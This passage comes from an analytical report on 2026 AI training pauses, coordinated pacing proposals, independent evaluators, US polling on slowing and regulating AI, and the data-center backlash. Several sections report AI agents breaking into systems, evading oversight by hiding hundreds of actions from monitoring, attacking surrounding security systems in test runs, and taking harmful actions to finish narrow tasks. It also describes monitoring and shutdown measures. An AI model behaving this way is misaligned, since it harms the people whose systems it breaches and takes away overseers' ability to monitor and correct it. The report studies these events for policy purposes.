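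Outsiders cannot easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start. But it also cites the best evidence that the delay is real, the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 for its stock market listing. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its models from theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be accurate.

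The financial cost is harder to estimate. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company training on 100,000 chips, and pausing its largest run for weeks probably cost it more.

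### The calls to slow down together

While the companies paused on their own, their staff and leaders also began to ask for a slowdown that everyone would share. The employees titled their July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei used the phrase in September for his own plan.

Amodei gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He wrote that today's models are "an almost endless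 gold mine of insight" and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, access similar to an employee's so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, so a lack of will is not the only reason companies have no agreement on pace.

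He also presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every developer slows equally, none loses its place, so a joint slowdown is much easier to support than a unilateral one. An executive can therefore endorse the idea without offering to give up anything.

The leaders of three other AI companies expressed support, but only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a specific commitment. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a primary topic of recent discussions at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, answered "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities, as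 Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Companies could then still build and use stronger models internally, which is where Amodei sees much of the danger. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's new measure was to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. He had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks 85 would have been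 more accurate than 50.

The comparison is less one-sided than Häggström suggests. He supposes that once AI is building its own successors, Claude would reach the level he fears after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, which is within the range of Plan C. Amodei wants Congress to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations and fall within the range of Plan B. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Anthropic exempts safety research from the rule, so its safety teams would get a two-week head start with each new model. But the company decides what counts as safety research and can end the experiment at any time.

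### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic began to carry out its evaluator pledge within about a month. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give the promised access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with several others, including Hugging Face. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without prior approval, subject to what Anthropic called limited redactions.

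The first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), tested that promise. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Straits Times, it found that AI's help made progress nearly twice as fast. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

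That is a legitimate reason for redacting evidence, since publishing a faster way to build AI would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The arrangement is still an improvement, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are missing.

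The size of the team is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* praised both companies for letting evaluators in but concluded that neither was providing the full access it had promised, partly because each had intellectual property to protect.

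METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year and published results on October 22. According to The Straits Times, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review shows why outside access is valuable, but it does not establish that OpenAI now has a permanent team of the kind Altman promised.

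### Safety or embarrassment

Three of the decisions are hard to explain as responses to embarrassment. Anthropic held back Mythos months before the break-ins became public. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its own tests, even though it could have argued that Astra had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said its November delay did not follow any incident.

The other training pauses followed incidents, and the companies resumed once they had repaired the systems involved. Any careful company would do that after an accident, so these pauses are little evidence of whether a company would stop for a danger that had not yet caused one. Even the August decision on Astra came only weeks after OpenAI's worst public failure, so embarrassment may have made the company more cautious about a model it would otherwise have released sooner.

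Anthropic also had commercial reasons to look careful. It announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut. Nolan reported that its shares jumped on the news, and The Straits Times put the rise at about 8 percent in early trading. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may explain only part of the rise, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a serious loss. Amodei, however, called the setbacks to Anthropic's internal and commercial launches "costly delays", in a passage quoted by Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both can be true if investors value a reputation for caution more than an earlier release.

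It is harder to tell whether the time went to security or to misalignment, because the incidents involved both. ITPro quotes Anthropic as attributing its own cases to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". One of the alignment issues was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Stronger barriers around a misaligned model limit what it can do but don't change its aims.

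OpenAI did work on both. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It also expects its teams to pause any activity that its monitors flag as a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September OpenAI described a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own results on a test it designed after the incident, and a model that behaves well on a familiar kind of test may not do so on a new kind.

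On September 1, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Later that month it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorized behavior. Before resuming frontier training on October 1, OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to its October 23 account. These are measures for containing a misaligned model, and OpenAI put them in place in 11 days. Amodei estimated that real progress on alignment itself would take a year or two.

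## What Americans tell pollsters about slowing and regulating AI

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. A government would almost certainly have to impose a slowdown of a year or more, and elected officials will hesitate if they expect voters to object. Polls can show whether a politician who slowed AI would be acting with or against public opinion, though they can't measure political will directly.

### Most Americans want AI to slow down

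In a poll conducted by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. The center interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone, drawing them from a panel whose members are recruited at random and so tend to represent the country better than volunteers do.

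Other pollsters got almost the same number earlier in the year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported 63 percent in a February Pew Research Center survey, and YouGov (2026) found 65 percent around the end of May. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 55 percent thought slowing AI down would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, gave people a choice of four courses US companies could take.

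| Poll in 2026 | Sample | What the question offered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, or "not sure" | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right pace, 16% not sure | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Economist/YouGov, May 29–June 1 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 65% too quickly, 1% too slowly, 22% right pace | YouGov |
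| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 1,277 adults | Slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | Reuters/Ipsos |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, about a quarter right | Labow |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | US adults | Four options for US companies, including a stop and a slowdown | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University |

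The majority worried about AI's speed does not seem to depend on pressing undecided people for an answer. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose. AP-NORC's results include almost no undecided respondents, yet the share worried about speed is practically the same. Larger shares answered "about right" and "too slow" instead. The two surveys were seven months apart, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with most people having a real, if general, opinion about the pace of AI.

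Small differences between polls mean little. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reported 71 percent from another Economist/YouGov survey, taken a few weeks before the one that found 65 percent. Nothing obvious happened in those weeks to make people less worried, and sampling error or a change in the question could explain the gap.

### Slowing down and stopping

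Support for stopping AI depends on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, and only 30 percent of respondents chose to stop AI. Although the surveys were a year apart and worded their proposals differently, the most likely explanation for such a large gap is that many people would accept a pause but prefer something milder.

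YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News from September 16 to 18 (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

In September, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported on a poll about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58 percent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

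Quinnipiac's three in ten is therefore a better starting point for estimating how many Americans would make a halt their first choice than the two-thirds who back a pause when a pollster proposes one. Adding the people who chose a slowdown brings Quinnipiac's total to 77 percent, so a president who proposed to slow AI without stopping it would start with the support of most of the public.

### Regulation by institutions that few people trust

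Support for regulation is even broader. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent would not. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, which also used a probability-based panel. Two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 54 percent of Republicans, and 22 percent of adults said it was doing about the right amount.

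The pattern holds in Georgia, a closely contested state. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely voters said the government should do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Sixty-one percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats held this view. The University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters for the poll from October 7 to 15.

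People want this regulation, but most don't expect the government to do it well. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and in Quinnipiac's poll 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, the top three choices were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. The companies came fourth.

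Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. In the ABC poll two weeks later, 49 percent trusted neither. The higher figure is weak evidence that trust fell, because nearly two in ten of AP-NORC's respondents said they trusted both parties equally, and the ABC results leave little room for such an answer. A politician who takes up AI safety could win over a large part of the electorate, but because these voters trust neither party, neither has much reason to fear losing them to the other.

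### What has changed since 2021

Most apparent trends in opinion about AI come from comparing different questions, but measuring a trend requires asking the same question repeatedly. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an August 2023 survey in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI down and a March 2026 Ipsos survey in which 66 percent of Americans agreed that it needed to slow down. These figures and AP-NORC's 64 percent don't establish that support for a slowdown is falling, because the first survey measured voters' preferences, the second measured agreement with a statement, and AP-NORC's measured judgments about speed.

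The longest series is Pew's. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) gives these shares for "more concerned":

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
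| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short description of AI as programs that learn human tasks, such as recognizing speech. By December 2022 it had dropped the description, and the result was almost identical, so the new wording doesn't explain the later rise in concern. Nearly all of that rise came in the next eight months, when ChatGPT was new. Concern has barely changed since, even though AI has become far more capable and about half of adults now use chatbots.

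Although overall concern has been stable, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. It changed much less among older groups. Jobs are probably part of the reason. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent over the same two years.

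Answers to other repeated questions followed a different pattern. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026, with young adults again shifting the most. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points since April 2025. On these measures, opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026, but it has not declined steadily since 2023.

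Quinnipiac repeated its question in September, after AI companies had disclosed the summer's break-ins by their own agents. It found that 53 percent expected more harm than good, practically the same as in March. The question is about daily life, so it could miss a growing fear of rogue systems. But if the incidents had alarmed the public as much as they alarmed researchers, answers to a general question about harm would probably have shifted somewhat. People who already thought AI was moving too fast may have taken the incidents as confirmation.

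Party differences may be changing faster than overall opinion. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, but by June 2025 the parties were about even, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Around the end of May 2026, YouGov found that 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's September poll found a 22-point gap between the parties.

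These polls come from different pollsters with different samples, and CBS News found only a week before AP-NORC that views on AI did not closely follow party lines. But a widening partisan gap would not be surprising, because President Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and voters often follow their party's leader. Republicans were divided on his handling of AI in the ABC poll, with 80 percent of those who identify with his MAGA movement approving, compared with 49 percent of the others.

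### How the wording of a China question changes the majority

The main argument against a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. The share of Americans who accept this argument depends heavily on how pollsters word the question.

When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead, 73 percent chose safety and 23 percent chose staying ahead. The December 2025 *Fox News Poll* (Balara 2025) posed a similar choice. Eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach that manages potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. These results suggest that only about a fifth of the public cares more about staying ahead than about safety.

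When AP-NORC asked people to rate several government priorities one by one, slightly less than half rated competing with China as extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Apparent support for competing has now risen from a fifth of the public to a majority.

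The same person could give all of these answers, and a campaigner on either side could quote her accurately. Suppose she wants AI to be safe and also wants her country to lead. If a pollster makes her choose, she picks safety. If she can rate each goal separately, she may call both very important. If the question is only whether America should be faster than China, she has no reason to say no.

Her answers can also be compatible as policy. The United States could slow down and stay ahead if China slowed down too, as in Plan A, or if the US government held China back, as in Plan B. Her two wishes conflict only if America slows down and China does not. It would be useful for pollsters to describe that situation and ask what she would do.

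The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, came close to asking this question in 2023. Vox reported that YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the institute and put the argument about China to them in five questions. Most rejected the argument every time. In one question, 67 percent said the government should restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk that American companies fall behind China, and 14 percent disagreed.

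This is some evidence that people keep their opinion when they hear a counterargument, but it is three years old and comes from a group with a position to defend. A sentence in a questionnaire is also a weaker test than an election campaign, in which voters would hear for months from politicians they trust that a slowdown means surrender to China. Vox itself noted that answers about a technology that does not yet exist are hard to interpret.

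Quinnipiac's phrase "even if it slows down AI development" has another weakness. Most Americans already want AI to slow down, so for them a slowdown is a second benefit rather than a drawback. A question that measured political will would have to name something respondents value and might lose. Pollsters could ask, for example, whether people would accept a slowdown that delayed new medical treatments by several years, since medical discoveries are among the few things Americans told CBS News they were optimistic about. The 86 percent majority shows that regulation is popular, but without a tradeoff of that kind it is weak evidence of what the public would give up to get it.

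### How much AI matters to voters

A politician also needs to know whether voters care enough about AI to change their vote. Pollsters measure an issue's salience, or how high it ranks among people's concerns, by asking an open question, such as what the country's most important problem is, or by having people rank a list. An open question is the harder test because the pollster does not mention AI first.

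Direct questions can make an issue look decisive when it is not. Public Citizen's memo cites a poll in which 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. The question leaves out the cost of living, immigration and everything else on which the same candidates disagree, and it gives respondents a reason to favor regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), a newsletter review published days before the November elections, concluded that polls showed broad wariness of AI but voters did not yet rank it high among the issues that decide their votes. A newsletter's summary is weaker evidence than a survey, but its conclusion would help explain why candidates could disappoint large majorities on AI without much fear of losing votes.

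When few people base their vote on an issue, lawmakers listen more to donors and organized groups that care about it intensely. Public support for regulating AI would then matter less than its size suggests, until an event or a campaign made AI important to many more voters.

### Which dangers people have in mind

Americans rank loss of control high among the AI problems they want the government to prevent. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held each view.

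Far fewer people expect the worst outcome. The ABC poll asked whether the growth of AI carried a high risk of various harms, with these results:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73 percent
- The elimination of many jobs: 65 percent
- People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62 percent
- Greater economic inequality: 54 percent
- Human extinction: 33 percent

A third of the country is still a remarkable share for a danger that most people knew only from films a few years ago. But Quinnipiac's headline figure, that 73 percent are concerned about a threat to human survival, greatly overstates the fear. Only 38 percent were very concerned, and the other 35 percent were "somewhat concerned" that future systems "could potentially" threaten survival. A person can be somewhat concerned about that while thinking it very unlikely.

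People also worry more about misuse than about misalignment. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. CBS News found the same order. Public pressure might therefore produce rules against misuse, which can limit who may use a dangerous model but would do little about a company that uses a misaligned model inside its own laboratory to build the next one.

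### Public opinion and the five tiers

Americans would accept more action to slow and regulate AI than the companies and the government had taken by the end of 2026. Most favor a slower pace and binding standards, so leaders who decline to impose them can't fairly blame voters. The polls also don't suggest that a company would anger the public by delaying a model for safety. But they can't show whether a company would actually delay one, so they do little to distinguish Plan C from Plan D.

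These poll results are more relevant to Plans A and B, which need a government that can defend its decision for years. A domestic law that slowed every American developer would begin with broad support. That support would be less secure if China kept going, because answers about that scenario depend most on the question's wording. Plan A would also require Americans to accept Chinese inspectors or monitoring devices in their data centers. None of the questions above mentions inspectors, and the 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast may not welcome them.

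Concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than it is in the United States, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). An American president who wanted a wide international agreement might therefore find American voters easier to convince than voters in partner countries.

The strongest resistance to AI in these polls is to data centers, which people can see. In the ABC survey, 66 percent opposed new data centers in the United States and 72 percent opposed one in their own community, including 58 percent of Republicans. Georgia voters who opposed more data centers cited the environment, nearby residents' quality of life, and water and electricity use.

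## The backlash against AI from left and right, and what it demands

The residents who fight data centers are part of a wider backlash that also includes progressives, Trump loyalists, unions, churches, parents and people who fear human extinction. Unlike poll respondents, organized groups can get a company's building permit denied or a politician voted out. Whether they add to the political will for AI safety depends on what they want, and slowing frontier AI is not the main aim of most of them.

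### Who belongs to it, and why

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, leads the left wing of the backlash. He has objected mainly to who controls AI. In March, he said the country could not let "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide its future (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his partner on the bill, spoke of surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Sanders put more emphasis on the danger of machines escaping control. In a letter of August 10, Sanders (2026) reminded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of the pauses their companies had promised and asked them to keep those promises.

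On the right, the best-known critic is Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and now a podcast host, who warns that AI will take Americans' jobs. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump* reported that in May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First. The letter objected to "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also puts jobs first and says voters at home worry about power bills. Former representative Marjorie Taylor Greene's complaint is about property rights. She argued that seizing private land to power a future Skynet was hardly Republican, according to Newsbeast's *Η εξέγερση κατά των data centers ενώνει δεξιά και αριστερά στις ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek summary of a Wired report.

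Unions are divided over AI along trade lines. Actors and teachers fear that AI will replace them, while construction workers can earn good wages building data centers. Representative André Carson, an Indiana Democrat who supports a federal moratorium on data center construction, said in *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (Office of Rep. André Carson, 2026) that data centers could create "good union jobs" and also eliminate jobs.

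Religious leaders mostly accept AI as a tool but object to it replacing people. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical minister, wants AI that cures diseases, but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 dealt with lost jobs, autonomous weapons, misinformation and concentrated power, but did not mention superintelligence or extinction, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) noted. Parents' groups such as Parents RISE! want to stop companies from building chatbots that form emotional attachments with children.

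Residents near proposed data centers have turned out in the largest numbers. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a September 2025 planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 people. Hundreds came to oppose a billion-dollar project. More than 100 of them spoke, and the meeting lasted past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Dan Bonello, an organizer, said the opponents ranged from goths with nose rings to "grandmas with walkers" and insisted that the cause was not political.

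Six months later, 200 people who fear extinction gathered in San Francisco for the largest AI safety protest in US history. "This technology threatens everybody's life," said Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The protest's head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, chose a demand that he thought employees of AI companies could support, instead of trying to attract the biggest crowd. He had earlier gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind to demand that it stop releasing models if every other company agreed to stop too. Four months after the strike, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined, and he answered, "I think so."

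### What joins them and what divides them

These groups all distrust technology companies and feel that strangers are making decisions about their lives. Kristen Gonzalez, a New York state senator who sponsored limits on data centers, said that if Big Tech was "coming onto our turf, it should be on our terms". An actor whose voice a company has copied, or a parent who discovers what a chatbot has told their child, could say much the same. The Jerusalem Post's *Steve Bannon sides with progressive Democrats in battle over AI data centers*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, lists the concerns Bannon's camp shares with Sanders's: power and water use, job losses, distrust of technology companies, and surveillance. The list doesn't include AI takeover, although both men have warned about it.

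AI safety advocates and local opponents of data centers disagree about the environment. Press accounts cite water use more often than any other reason for local opposition, but Understanding AI argues that data centers use little water compared with factories or farms. Many AI safety advocates agree, so an alliance with local campaigns would require them to support an argument they think is wrong. Some progressives dismiss talk of extinction as a way for companies to advertise their products. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, attended a joint protest in Britain and found most of the speeches "frankly dumb". He thought the other group was just against big technology companies in general.

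AI's critics on the left and right disagree more deeply about China. Sanders wants an agreement with Beijing and invited Chinese scientists to speak at a panel in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft. The Humans First letter promised "American strength", and its signatories would probably not accept Chinese inspectors. Democrats are also split. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called a moratorium on data centers "idiocy" because China would move faster.

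They also want different things from government. Sanders wants a new cabinet-level agency, and Humans First wants an executive order from a president it trusts. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida would give local governments more power to block projects. Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accuses the federal government of joining Silicon Valley in a "transhumanist project" to supplant the family.

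### Statements that cross party lines

Despite these disagreements, members of both camps have signed the same documents. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on October 22, 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen. By late July 2026, the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures.

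The signatories may not all want the same thing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Others plainly want a ban. The statement is thirty-odd words long and has no enforcement clause, so people with either view could sign it, which helps to explain why the list is so long.

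*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March with 33 principles. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, Bannon and Rice endorsed it. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence, but most of its principles concern children, jobs, privacy and legal liability. One principle would forbid companies to design AI systems that can "autonomously self-improve", which would probably rule out the handoff to AI researchers that Plans C and D depend on.

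The Humans First letter makes a smaller request, and makes it to Trump, who could grant it. The signatories, who include dozens of pastors, want him to require testing and government approval of dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the signatories compared this to the controls on nuclear material and the certification of aircraft. Approval is the difficult part, since Straight Arrow News' *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* reports that officials who supported testing had not supported giving the government a veto.

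None of these documents required much sacrifice from their signers. Bannon perhaps risked the most, because he publicly opposed a president whose supporters he depends on for his audience. He has also endorsed the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to halt data center construction. But elected Republicans have not followed him. By September the Senate version had no co-sponsors, and all 14 supporters of the House version were Democrats.

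### Data center fights up to October 2026

Local opponents were stopping projects well before national politicians noticed. Data Center Watch estimated that activists and local officials blocked or delayed $98 billion worth of proposed data centers between March and June 2025, according to Dagens' *America turns against AI data centers*. That total includes delayed projects, so it overstates what the industry permanently lost. That autumn, Google withdrew a request to rezone 468 acres in Indianapolis minutes before a council vote. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had adopted moratoria on data center construction, according to Sanders's office.

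Electricity prices helped spread the opposition. Dagens cites a Bloomberg analysis in which bills near major data center clusters had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years, though a typical household's increase would be much smaller. Penney (2026), in *Data Centers Are Not the Villain*, blames years of underinvestment in power. Both explanations can be partly right, because a large new customer raises prices most where the grid has little spare capacity. Utilities also sometimes spread the cost of new power lines across all their customers.

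In April Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centers. AP's *Data Center Boom Meets Resistance in Maine* (2026) reported that supporters wanted to give towns time to examine proposals, while opponents warned that local builders and unions would miss the chance to learn the work. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill because it would have stopped a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

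On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, ordered a moratorium of up to one year on new data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (AP, 2026) reports that she cited utility bills, water and noise. The state will lift the moratorium once it finishes writing environmental standards. Hochul gave up less than Mills would have, because New York had not attracted the largest data centers. Still, developers of more than 12 gigawatts of large projects, including data centers, were waiting to connect to the state's grid. Elsewhere, most restrictions were still local. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict construction, but only New York had a statewide moratorium in force.

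In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had promoted data centers for their economic benefits, ordered a pause on some projects. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, also moved to restrict some. Texas is better evidence than New York that officials will accept an economic cost, because it is one of the industry's main locations and companies want to build there. But Abbott's order covered only part of the industry, and it came less than three months before an election. On August 31, Trump wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor".

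### Would fewer data centers slow frontier training?

New York's threshold is low enough to cover the sites that frontier developers use. If each chip draws one to two kilowatts, including its cooling, a training run on 100,000 chips needs roughly 100 to 200 megawatts. But a company can build those sites in another state. Digital Realty, a data center operator, told Reuters that the moratorium would probably push investment out of New York (*New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). Moving a project may delay it by months, especially if the new site has to wait for a grid connection. As long as most states with land and power welcome the industry, a moratorium in one of them mainly changes where companies train their models.

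Any effect would also be delayed, because large data centers take a year or more to build. A permit refused in 2026 would reduce computing power in 2027 or 2028 and would not affect training runs already under way. Companies could then reduce the shortage for training by serving fewer customers. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve 70 percent of computing power for outside customers would prevent that, but no data center moratorium includes such a rule.

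The federal bill would be much harder to avoid. It would halt the construction of new data centers and the expansion of existing ones nationwide, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). It would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without equivalent protections, so companies could not simply ship their American chips abroad. Within a few years, this would slow the growth of computing power, and so probably progress in frontier AI. But training could continue in existing data centers, and better algorithms would let companies do more with the same chips.

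### The demands compared with the tiers

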